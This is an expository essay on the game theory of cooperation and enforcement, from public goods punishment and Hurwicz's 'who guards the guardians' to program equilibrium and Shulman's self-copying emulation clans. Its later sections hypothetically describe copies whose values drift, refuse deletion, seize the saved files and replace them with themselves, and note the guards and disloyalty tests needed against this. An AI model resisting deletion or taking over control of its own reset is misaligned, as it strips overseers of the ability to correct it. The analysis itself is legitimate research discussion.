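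Being able to foresee the collapse doesn't help much. In a one-shot game, a selfish agent wouldn't punish at a loss to itself, because the free riding has already happened. In a repeated game, punishing can benefit the punisher later. Suppose one member can reform a free rider by spending 0.4. Each later contribution from the reformed member returns 0.3 to the punisher, who recovers the 0.4 after two rounds. But the other members also get 0.3 each without spending anything, so each would rather wait for someone else to punish, as in the Snowdrift game. Henrich and Boyd note that where punishers gain more than they spend, they may spread at first but can't exceed a modest frequency. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, each contribution returns only 0.03 to the punisher, so recovering the 0.4 would take 14 rounds.

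### Punishing those who don't punish

One solution is to punish second-order free riders too, but this seems to need a third level of punishers to watch the second, and so on. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 model covers every level with one rule: members must punish anyone who breaks the rule, and failing to punish counts as breaking it. In the example above, a member who declined to spend 0.1 on punishing could lose up to 1.8 when punished by the other nine.

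This argument holds whatever the rule requires. The same nine punishers could make everyone throw away 1 unit per round for nobody's benefit, since anyone who refused would lose 1.8. Boyd and Richerson made this point in their title, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. A state of devils could therefore be stable even if its rules were bad for every devil in it.

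Agents also rarely use the higher levels of punishment. When almost everyone contributes, there are few occasions to punish, and even fewer to punish someone who failed to punish. Selection then does little to keep agents willing to punish those who don't. Henrich and Boyd rely instead on conformism, a weak tendency to copy what most of the group does. Conformism only needs to outweigh a very small disadvantage, such as the 0.009 in the example. But Kant's devils wouldn't have this tendency, because a selfish agent has no reason to copy the majority when it could earn more by acting differently.

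Agents could also coordinate punishment so that each punisher loses less. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models agents that signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others signal too. Each punisher loses less as more take part. Because punishers wait for a quorum, a lone punisher among defectors doesn't ruin itself by attacking all of them, so this kind of punishment can spread when rare. The quorum also gives some punishers a selfish reason to continue. If a group has exactly as many punishers as it needs, one that quits ends the punishment and loses the cooperation it supported. A punisher gains by leaving the work to others only when the group has more punishers than it needs.

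### Punishing by refusing to help

Agents can also punish free riders by no longer doing them favours, which saves the punisher resources. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models groups whose members first decide whether to contribute to a common good. They then play a mutual aid game in which one random member at a time needs help, and each of the others can give up c to provide it with a benefit b. A strategy called Shunner contributes, helps members in good standing, and refuses to help anyone who didn't contribute. By refusing, a Shunner keeps both c and its good reputation, since everyone knows that the other member was in bad standing.

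Members who contribute and help everybody are now at a disadvantage, because they spend c on people whom Shunners refuse to help. Mistakes increase this disadvantage, because they keep putting members in temporary bad standing, and Shunners save c whenever they refuse to help one of them. Under costly punishment, by contrast, mistakes weaken enforcement, because punishers lose some of their own payoff each time they punish one.

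Suppose a group has ten members, b = 2, c = 1, mutual aid lasts ten rounds on average, and mistakes are negligible. In each round, a member has a one in ten chance of receiving 18 and a nine in ten chance of losing 1, an average gain of 0.9. An excluded free rider therefore loses 9 units in all, far more than the 0.7 it gains by not contributing. The threat of exclusion would also enforce any other rule that reduces a member's payoff by less than 9, including a harmful one.

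The scheme requires everybody to know everybody else's record. Panchanathan and Boyd did not analyse what happens when members disagree about who did what, because the mathematics became intractable. Shunners also have trouble spreading from small numbers in the most likely setting, a population that already practises mutual aid but ignores contributions. A Shunner refuses to help its neighbours because they haven't contributed, and they then refuse to help it because it turned away people they consider respectable. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more the Shunner loses. In one of their examples with long-lasting mutual aid, Shunners could invade only if assortment was very high, such as r = 0.5, the relatedness of full siblings.

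### Freedom to stay out

Costly punishment is even harder to start, because a lone punisher among defectors has to pay to fine all of them. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that punishers can become established if agents are free not to play. They simulated a population of 100 in which five random agents at a time could join a public goods game with a multiplier of 3. Contributing cost 1, and a punisher could fine each defector 1 at a cost of 0.3 per defector. Agents who stayed out received a safe income of 1, which is more than they would earn in a game full of defectors but less than the profit of 2 they would earn in a game full of contributors.

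When defectors are common, staying out is better than playing, so non-participants take over. Most games then have very few players. In a game with only two, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor, so even a selfish agent gains by contributing. Contributors multiply, and games grow until each contributor gets back less than it puts in. Defectors then invade and the cycle repeats, unless the contributors punish them. Punishment keeps defectors out and stops the cycle, usually for a long time.

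With rare mutations, everyone punished 72% of the time, everyone contributed without punishing 14% of the time, nobody took part 9% of the time, and everyone defected 5% of the time. When all five agents had to play, everyone defected essentially all the time.

Second-order free riders can still drift in among the punishers. Punishing them too made surprisingly little difference, because they can be recognised only when there are defectors they fail to punish, and punishers, second-order free riders and defectors rarely exist together. Punishing those who stayed out lowered the share of time with universal punishment from 72% to 40%, because it made it harder for the population to escape defection. Hauert and colleagues give climate preservation as an example of a public good that nobody can opt out of. Their model predicts widespread defection in such cases, unless something else gets punishment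 started.

### Making second-order free riders visible

If second-order free riders are hard to see when everyone contributes, a few permanent defectors might expose them. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, Sasaki and Uchida (2025) studied agents that meet once and know each other's reputations. Reciprocators who have just received help will help their next partner. Otherwise, they help partners with a good reputation and give up some of their own payoff to fine those with a bad one. These reciprocators can coexist stably with permanent defectors. Unconditional helpers can't invade the mixture, because helping defectors gives them a bad reputation and exposes them to fines.

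Without punishment, reciprocators make up (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the stable mixture, or half if b = 3 and c = 1. Punishment raises this share. It also raises average payoffs, despite the money spent on fines, if helping is productive enough and a fine takes enough from its target relative to what it costs the punisher. The mixture survives a small complexity cost, which would undermine tit-for-tat. But Sasaki and Uchida assume an infinite population in which reputations are public and never wrong. And reciprocators can't spread until their share exceeds a threshold.

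When agents pay for enforcement in advance, second-order free riders, who don't pay for it, can be identified even if everyone contributes to the common good. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010), agents can pay into an enforcement fund before the public goods game begins. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying for a police force instead of taking the law into one's own hands. The fund fines free riders and can also fine anyone who didn't pay into it.

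The setting was nearly the same as in the 2007 model, with a fee of 0.7 for the fund. When the fund fined non-payers, all agents eventually paid both the contribution and the fee. When it didn't, only about a seventh of the population paid the fee in the long run. Agents who paid for the fund outcompeted those who punished privately if the fund fined non-payers. Otherwise, private punishers made up about 95% of the population.

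Keeping the fund stable lowers a member's earnings from 2 to 1.3 per game, because members pay the fee even when there is nobody to fine. That is still more than the 1 they would earn by staying out. As before, staying out has to be possible, since compulsory games ended in universal free riding.

The agents in this model don't care about each other or obey a higher authority. They simply imitate those who earn more, and they end up with something like a police force. Of these models, this one probably comes closest to Kant's state of devils, but Sigmund and colleagues left open how agents would set up the fund and assumed that it would spend its money as intended.

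### Guarding the guards

Some economists say that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, because no player gains by changing strategy alone. The economist Leonid Hurwicz objected in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that this argument covers only legal moves. Players can also break the rules in what Hurwicz called the true game, so a law that works when players make only legal moves may fail once somebody can bribe the guard.

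Suppose a guard catches one of the ten devils free riding. The fine is 1, and the guard may keep a third of it, so both gain from any bribe between 0.33 and 1. If they settle on 0.5, free riding is profitable again, because it saves 0.7. Raising the fine helps even if every guard is corrupt. A guard won't accept a bribe smaller than a third of the fine, so if free riders are always caught, any fine above 2.1 still deters them, because the bribe would exceed the 0.7 they save. Letting the guard keep the whole fine would leave no room for a bribe, but it would also give the guard the strongest reason to fine innocent people. The devils would then need a court to review fines and someone to oversee its judges.

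Hurwicz argued that this regress can end. Three guards could stand in a circle, with the first watching the treasure and the third guard, the second watching the first, and the third watching the second. Hurwicz added that this works only if watching a guard makes that guard honest. Selfish guards might instead split the treasure three ways, since nobody outside the circle is watching them.

If voters outside the circle of enforcers can remove the officials who supervise the guards, those officials have a reason to keep the guards honest. But voting is also a contribution to a public good. A voter who finds out which officials are corrupt bears the whole burden of doing so, shares the benefit with everyone else, and rarely decides the election. Elections make the burden of punishing an official very small, but do not eliminate it.

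Ambition can also end the regress. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share on to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, eventually set up a sting operation that led to arrests. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe that they acted from self-interest, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Selfish enforcement worked here because some officials had more to gain from exposing the bribes than from sharing them. The same motive would have kept them quiet if their share of the bribes had been larger or their prospects of promotion poorer.

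Hurwicz also believed that some people, whom the lecture calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and the power to discourage it in others. Societies that work well try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. An intervenor doesn't have to be selfless, since someone can refuse a bribe out of respect for the law without caring about anybody's payoff. But an intervenor who refuses a bribe that would have been safe to take isn't selfish either. Hurwicz thought intervenors were rare and that enforcement could sometimes succeed without them.

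### Do some members have to lose by enforcing the rules?

The game theorist Ken Binmore holds that lasting social arrangements are self-enforcing conventions. In this view, everyone in a society, including the police and judges, does best by playing their part as long as the others play theirs. The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala calls the mechanism weak reciprocity, in which agents cooperate, withdraw cooperation or punish when doing so benefits them in the long run.

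Bowles and Gintis hypothesize in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* that many humans are disposed to punish those who break rules that benefit the group, "even when this reduces their fitness relative to other group members." Not everyone needs this disposition, since a fifth of the population were non-reciprocators in a simulation in an earlier version of the paper (2000).

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a cost. *Reciprocity* (Guala 2012) distinguishes the absolute cost of punishing, what a punisher loses after subtracting its own benefit, from the relative cost, how much worse it does than group members who don't punish. For example, a punisher that spends 0.1 on a reform worth 0.3 to every member gains 0.2 and bears only a relative cost. Kant's devils could keep order as long as enforcement had no absolute cost, but in an evolving population even a relative cost can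 gradually eliminate the enforcers.

In a reply published with Guala's article, Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson define punishment as costly whenever its cost exceeds the punisher's private benefit, however slightly. They also deny that strong reciprocity requires uncoordinated punishment. Guala accepts that a small cost is still a cost, but thinks it matters little for designing institutions. People who think punishment has a small cost and people who think it has none would both advise keeping enforcers' costs low or making sure they recover them.

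Bowles also objects to designing institutions for devils because incentives can crowd out good will. In a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now treated it as a service they could buy, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

A weak fine can do the same kind of damage in the game with ten members. Suppose five contribute out of good will and five are selfish. An expected fine of 0.5 is too small to make the selfish members contribute, but it may lead the others to think they are allowed to free ride if they pay. A fine above 0.7 would make everyone contribute, even if it eroded their good will. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous where enforcement is too weak to work by itself, and it can't happen among devils because they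 have no good will to lose.

### Commons, camps and raiding parties

Between about 1200 and 1800, villages in Trentino, in the Italian Alps, adopted written charters to prevent overgrazing of their common pastures. The economist Marco Casari studied more than two hundred of them. As Guala recounts, the villages appointed guards who could fine offenders and keep a third of the money, and they similarly rewarded ordinary members who reported violations. A court settled disputes. New members needed the consent of more than a simple majority. Villagers couldn't sell their rights to the pasture but could pass them on to their heirs, so families had reason to think generations ahead.

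The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar features in long-lasting commons on six continents, including stable membership, paid monitoring, and fines that increased with repeated or serious offences. As the theory of selfish enforcement recommends, these institutions make punishment profitable for the punisher and lengthen the relationship between members. But the villagers were not purely selfish, so their success can't show that the same rules would have worked without any good will. Guards collected most of their fines from trespassers and rarely fined members. Casari's records don't show whether members feared the fines or would mostly have obeyed anyway.

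In small societies without courts or police, people seem to avoid forms of punishment that do the punisher much harm. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner analysed 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. Most consisted of criticism, ridicule or similar disapproval. Only 2% involved physical confrontation, and nobody was seriously injured. About 8% had some negative consequence for the punishers, including broken friendships and the loss of a group member. None of these episodes concerned sharing or economic free riding. Guala concludes that punishers lost almost nothing materially.

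When free riders do lose something, the group may gain it. Guala retells the story of Cephu, an Mbuti hunter in the Congo who secretly moved his net in front of the others' during a collective hunt and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, and one said he could leave if he thought he was too important for the group. The few families with Cephu couldn't hunt efficiently alone, so he apologised. The rest of the camp then took all his meat, so they gained food by punishing him and lost nothing.

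Critics think Guala counts too few things as costs. In another published reply, Gabrielle Adams and Elizabeth Mullen cite research showing that people trust gossips less and that employers retaliate against whistle-blowers. If a damaged reputation leaves someone with fewer allies or mates, that is a material cost too, although it would be hard to measure in a camp.

Executions are a harder case for Guala, because the target may fight back and relatives may take revenge. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found reports of capital punishment in 24 of 50 foraging societies, and suspects that others concealed it because colonial governments treated it as murder. In six of the ten societies in a smaller sample, a close relative of the offender sometimes did the killing, usually by ambush. Having a relative do it removed the usual motive for revenge. The executioner still lost a relative and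 took some risk, while everyone else became safer without doing either. But executions rarely punished economic cheating. Only one of the 50 societies had a reported execution for cheating over meat and one for theft, compared with 11 for intimidation by sorcery.

The strongest field evidence that punishment supports cooperation on a large scale comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa with no central government. For a 2011 study, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd collected accounts of 88 Turkana raids on neighbouring groups. A raid typically involved several hundred warriors, most of whom were not related and did not deal with each other day to day. They risked death, while many who stayed at home shared in the benefits. Some warriors deserted or hung back out of cowardice, and their communities punished them with fines and collective beatings. The raiding parties were far larger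 than the groups in which reciprocity alone sustains cooperation in the models.

The Turkana punish in groups, as Guala would expect, and for a public good, as Bowles and Gintis would expect. It is much harder to establish whether the punishers lose anything overall. When many people share in a beating, each may lose so little that a slight improvement in standing would make up for it, and such benefits can take years to appear.

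## Theory for agents that copy themselves or read each other's code

Theorists built most of these models with animals in mind, including humans, and tended to assume that agents reproduce slowly, vary blindly, hide their motives, remember imperfectly and are distinct individuals. A self-propagating agent, such as intelligent software, could lack all five of these features.

### Speed, deliberate variation and perfect records

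In the replicator equation, faster reproduction by itself only makes the population reach the same end state sooner. But how fast agents reproduce compared with how fast they learn does matter. The fairness-minded learners in the simulations by McAvoy and colleagues needed time to win over selfish partners, and they may not have enough if agents copy themselves within minutes. Reputation also works less well if a defector can start again as a fresh copy under a new name.

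Intelligent agents can also choose how their successors differ from them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this might work for emulations, which are software models that mimic the behaviour of particular human brains. One could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

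With this kind of control, agents could check that their successors are still ready to retaliate, which could prevent the drift towards leniency that lets defectors invade reciprocators. But a selfish agent has little reason to check while nobody is defecting. Deliberate search also helps defectors, since an agent that looks for better strategies will notice when its partners have become too lenient.

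Perfect memory also has mixed effects. Accurate records make reputation much more effective, and when memory takes few resources, reciprocators are less disadvantaged by the complexity of their strategy. But even unlimited memory doesn't prevent indirect invasions, which can become easier when agents make fewer mistakes.

The other two assumptions, hidden motives and distinct individuals, make a bigger difference.

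### Programs that read each other

Visible motives can support cooperation even between agents that meet only once. Software can reveal more than its motives, because other software can read its code. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be compared with other files. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The programs read each other's code and then cooperate or defect on the players' behalf. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

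The players may be entirely selfish, and they may be institutions such as companies. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that one company can read another's bylaws.

The simplest cooperative program, which dates from the 1980s, cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two CliqueBots earn 2 each. Any other program earns at most 0 against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot won't help it. Switching to a defecting program saves a player 1, as defecting does in the ordinary game, but here the player also loses the partner's help, which is worth 3.

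CliqueBot is therefore an ESS, whereas the repeated prisoner's dilemma has none. CliqueBot can also invade a population of constant defectors, because it earns 0 against them, as they do against each other, and 2 against a copy of itself.

But CliqueBot is very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that adding a comment to one copy's code, which doesn't affect what the program does, is enough to make two copies defect against each other. Writing the same program in two different languages has the same effect. This is a serious problem for agents that change as they reproduce. If 1% of a population has an improved version of the code, those agents earn an average of 0.02 per meeting, while the rest earn 1.98. The improvement will die out unless it is worth more than the lost cooperation.

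### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's formal system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. The result follows from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. The formal system the FairBots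 use can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both cooperate.

1. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, so P is true.
2. The formal system can work this out from the two programs' code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

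A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved that the result still holds if FairBot searches only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. With a limit of ten characters, for example, a program couldn't even prove that a constant defector will defect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless there is a proof that the other will defect. This rule might seem more generous than FairBot's, but the argument is the same, with defection in place of cooperation.

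Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 0.1, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its decision. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, for ten levels on average, until one level cooperates outright and every level above it does the same. A constant defector gets an average payoff of only 0.3 from such a program. Cooperation is harder with three players, because each program has to simulate two others and the number of simulations can multiply at each level (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024).

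Oesterheld proved that FairBot, the simulating program and two other proof-based programs all cooperate with one another if their settings are suitable, although CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Agents with different origins could therefore cooperate without agreeing on a standard program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows that language models can already write programs for such games.

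### Can defectors still get in?

The table shows payoffs in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. It includes PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to take advantage of programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

| Payoff to, against | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
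|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

FairBot isn't an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), because it cooperates with rewritten versions of itself. Those versions earn 2 in every pairing, just as FairBot does, so they can spread by chance. CliqueBot avoids this only by defecting against harmless variants of itself. No program that cooperates with such variants can be an ESS.

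A rewritten FairBot does no damage, but unconditional cooperators can also drift into a population of FairBots. Once these cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population, constant defectors earn more than 2 on average and can invade. This threshold is close to the 63% at which defectors can invade tit-for-tat players in the earlier example.

But cooperation recovers more easily here, because FairBots lose nothing to defectors, whereas tit-for-tat players lose 1 to each defector before they recognize it. As the defectors spread, they drive out the unconditional cooperators they exploit. Any remaining FairBots then earn 2 from each other, while the defectors earn 0. Even if drift had eliminated FairBot, a few new FairBot mutants could spread among the defectors as soon as the mutants met each other.

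Duclaux and colleagues tested a length-limited FairBot and seven other programs, using the same payoffs. Every simulated population reached full cooperation from random starting shares. FairBot sometimes took over completely, but it usually coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a third program that cooperated with both. The results of two match-ups depended on an unsolved problem about proof length, for which the researchers first assumed one answer. When they assumed the opposite, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation. But the simulations used the replicator equation, which has no drift and no new mutants, so they couldn't show whether indirect invasions would later undo this cooperation.

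PrudentBot might prevent such invasions. An unconditional cooperator earns −1 from PrudentBot, so it can't drift into a population of PrudentBots. FairBot can still drift in, and if it replaced PrudentBot entirely, unconditional cooperators could then spread too. FairBot resembles a second-order free rider, since it cooperates but doesn't penalise others for being too lenient. If unconditional cooperators occasionally appeared, they would favour PrudentBot, which earns 3 from each of them while FairBot earns 2.

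It is less clear that PrudentBot works with limited resources. To cooperate with FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot would defect against an agent that always defects, which means proving that FairBot's search for a proof would fail. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether a proof of this can be about as short as the longest proof FairBot's search allows.

### Partly visible code

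These results assume that each program can read the other's exact source code. Barasz and colleagues call this assumption notably artificial, and they do not conclude that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore also gave programs incomplete information about each other. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of a program's uncertainty about the other's identity that this information removes. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it would cooperate with the other under full transparency.

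Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and the information concerned behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation when programs required only 50% confidence, but full transparency was necessary when they required certainty.

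These thresholds depend on which eight programs took part, and a good imitator could make them meaningless. A program that looks exactly like FairBot but defects earns 3 from each program willing to risk cooperating with it, while an honest FairBot earns 2. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always invisibly change what their programs do, the only stable outcomes in which neither randomises are those of the ordinary game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Publishing code therefore helps only if others can verify that the published code will be the code that runs.

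### Clans of copies

An agent that can copy itself may not need to deal with strangers. If copies share a disposition to help and interact only with each other, r (relatedness) in Hamilton's rule is close to 1. Selection then favours helping whenever it adds more to the recipient's reproduction than it takes from the helper's, even if the helper gives up its own existence.

Shulman argues that emulations would gain a great deal if copies accepted deletion. Human productivity varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so one could save an emulation at its most productive moment. For each short job, a new copy would start from that saved state, do the work and then be deleted, which frees the hardware for the next copy. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity severalfold. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but one that cared about its group's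 aims might accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganisms" for groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted in this way.

Competition could make superorganisms dominant. Copying an emulation is profitable as long as the copy earns more than it costs to run, so wages fall until they just cover the cost of hardware. Suppose hardware costs 1 per hour, an ordinary emulation does one job per hour, and each member of a superorganism does two. The superorganism can expand until a job pays 0.5, which is half of what an ordinary emulation needs to cover its hardware. Shulman's 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, made this argument about any intelligent software that is cheap to copy.

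Accepting deletion is biological altruism if each copy counts as an individual. But the motive may not be selfless, because some people would regard a copy's survival as their own. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers whether someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer favoured death.

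Even an agent that cares only about its own future selves has reason to make them care about each other. Suppose A is about to create two copies, B and C, and cares equally about what happens to both. If B cares only about itself, it may take a small gain that causes C a large loss, which A would consider a worse outcome. A would therefore prefer each copy to care about the other as much as about itself.

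Selfishness can then reappear between clans. Copies that would die for each other may be as indifferent to outsiders as the parochial agents in Wang and Wu's model. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack. The attacker would lose 90% of its own members to retaliation. For individuals who value their own lives, attacking would mean a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost members with new copies, so its members might see little reason not to attack.

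Copies might also make peace easier to enforce. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could form inspection teams with members from each. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would keep them from passing on secrets, so each side could let them in more safely.

### When copies diverge

Hamilton's rule depends on copies sharing a disposition, which common ancestry doesn't guarantee. If each copy had a 1% chance per day of changing so that it no longer helped the others, only about half of the original copies would still be helpers after 69 days. Copies that stopped helping would become common even sooner if they kept receiving help and reproducing, like the mutant that grows a green beard without helping others who have one.

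Shulman proposes deleting copies after a limited time and replacing them with fresh ones from the saved state. If the clan did this every day, only about 1% of its members would have changed by the time they were replaced. Before relying on a saved state, the clan could also test copies in staged situations and examine their software for signs of disloyalty.

Resetting a copy to an earlier state erases everything it has learned since. A clan can save a new state after its members have learned something useful, but that state may also contain a change in their values. Someone also has to carry out the resets. A copy whose values have changed may no longer agree to its own deletion, and if it controls the saved files, it could replace them with copies of itself. The clan would then need guards, which raises Hurwicz's question of who guards the guards.

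### Should identical reasoners expect to choose alike?

Copies might cooperate without caring about each other or reading each other's code. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players in a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma should expect to reach the same conclusion. He reasoned that each should therefore cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter later made a similar argument and called it superrationality.

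Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, model players who choose the same probability of cooperating but may make different moves. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 2p on average if both cooperate with probability p, so both should always cooperate. But with T = 10, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, they do best by cooperating 80% of the time. Each then earns 4.2 on average, compared with 4 if both always cooperate, because a player who defects alone gains more than the other loses.

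Sasidevan and Sinha also report the standard objection, which Ken Binmore set out at length. The objection is that the argument covers only outcomes in which both players act alike, and so treats two separate decisions as one collective decision. Equally rational players don't have to make the same choice, and if each chooses independently, defecting still earns more whatever the other does.

This objection is weaker for exact copies in the same situation. If their software always gives the same output for the same input, they can't make different choices. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is a reason to cooperate, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues explain in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) that one can instead ask what a designer of the agents' policies would choose. A designer who must install the same policy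 in both copies causes both choices, and would make them cooperate.

Selection can favour superrational agents whether or not their reasoning is sound. Copies that accept the argument earn 2 each when they meet, while copies that reject it earn 0 when they meet. In a mixed population, superrational agents do better if their partners' choices match their own often enough for assortment to exceed c/b, which is 1/3 with these payoffs. Both kinds of copy can be entirely selfish and disagree only about how to get the highest payoff. Divergence is again the danger, because a copy that has changed just enough to think "my twin will cooperate, so I'll defect" earns 3 if its twin does cooperate.

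### Competing now and spending later

Shulman has also argued that an agent with selfless aims can compete just as hard as a selfish one and spend its resources on those aims later. Suppose two agents can each double their resources every year. One wants to help others and gives away 5% of what it has at the end of each year. After 20 years it has only 36% as much as its selfish rival, and after 100 years only 0.6%. If it instead gives nothing away until the competition is over, it will have as much as its rival and can then give away all of it.

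Selection therefore doesn't have to eliminate selfless motives, as long as the agents that have them are patient. But cooperation is no more stable in the meantime. To keep up with selfish agents, a patient agent has to defect whenever they would gain by defecting, so its partners in a one-shot dilemma would be no better off than if it were selfish.

The competition may also never end. Shulman's paper on superorganisms discusses Robin Hanson's idea that competing space colonisers could "burn the cosmic commons", evolving to spend nearly everything they reach on colonising faster. An agent that spent resources on anything else would fall behind. Putting off that other spending makes sense only if the agent will eventually be able to spend without losing what it has left. That could happen if there were nothing left to colonise and property were secure, or if the competitors agreed to stop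 and could enforce the agreement.

An agent that waits to act on its selfless aims must also keep those aims while it waits. If a lineage has a 1% chance per year of losing them, only about 37% of such lineages will still have them after a century. Selection does nothing to prevent this loss, because patient selfless agents and selfish agents behave alike while they are competing. Selection may even speed it up, since Shulman notes that competition could force emulations to adopt changes that make them more productive but risk altering their values. An agent could protect its aims by refusing such changes, but then it would not compete as hard as its rivals.

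## Laboratory experiments with people

A person who cooperates in a laboratory experiment may care about the other player or may expect to earn more that way. Motives are similarly hard to infer from the behaviour of patient selfless agents, which act like selfish ones while they are competing. Experimenters can partly separate people's motives by paying them according to their scores and varying how much cooperation earns. If people cooperate when it pays and stop when it doesn't, self-interest can explain their behaviour. If they keep giving up money they have no chance of getting back, they must want something other than money, though not necessarily the other player's good.

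### Pairs who may meet again

In a typical experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two strangers play through computers, and after every round the game continues with a fixed probability w that both know. When the game ends, each player starts a new one with another partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on such games and their single-round versions, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people.

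Experiments around 1980 found that a higher w made people only somewhat more cooperative, but the participants played just one repeated game under each set of conditions. Experience matters a great deal. The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round, for payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Continuation probability w | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
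|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if w is at least 1/3. By these estimates, beginners cooperate about half the time even when w is far below 1/3, but only a fifth of players still cooperate in their fifteenth game. When w is high, players cooperate more as they gain experience.

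People don't always reach a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. With w = 0.875, for instance, 86% of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game in one experiment, but only about a third did in another. The temptation to defect was similar in the two games. They differed mainly in how much a cooperator lost by meeting a defector, which was a third of the gain from mutual cooperation in the first game and 3.5 times that gain in the second.

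People seem to worry that their partner won't cooperate. If a selfish player thinks the partner is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a constant defector, reciprocating is better only if w is above 2c/(b + c), which is 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. Where the payoffs and w met this stricter condition, 56% of players cooperated at the start of the seventh game, compared with 16% where they did not. Cooperation was high only where the condition held by a wide margin. The folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium selfish agents will reach, but these results suggest that people reach the cooperative one when trying for it is fairly safe.

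Dal Bó and Fréchette also describe an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens that tested motives more directly. Players chose one move to apply if the current round was the last and another if it wasn't. They defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew that the other player had. Most of the cooperation was therefore meant to get the partner to cooperate in later rounds.

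### Do generous people cooperate more?

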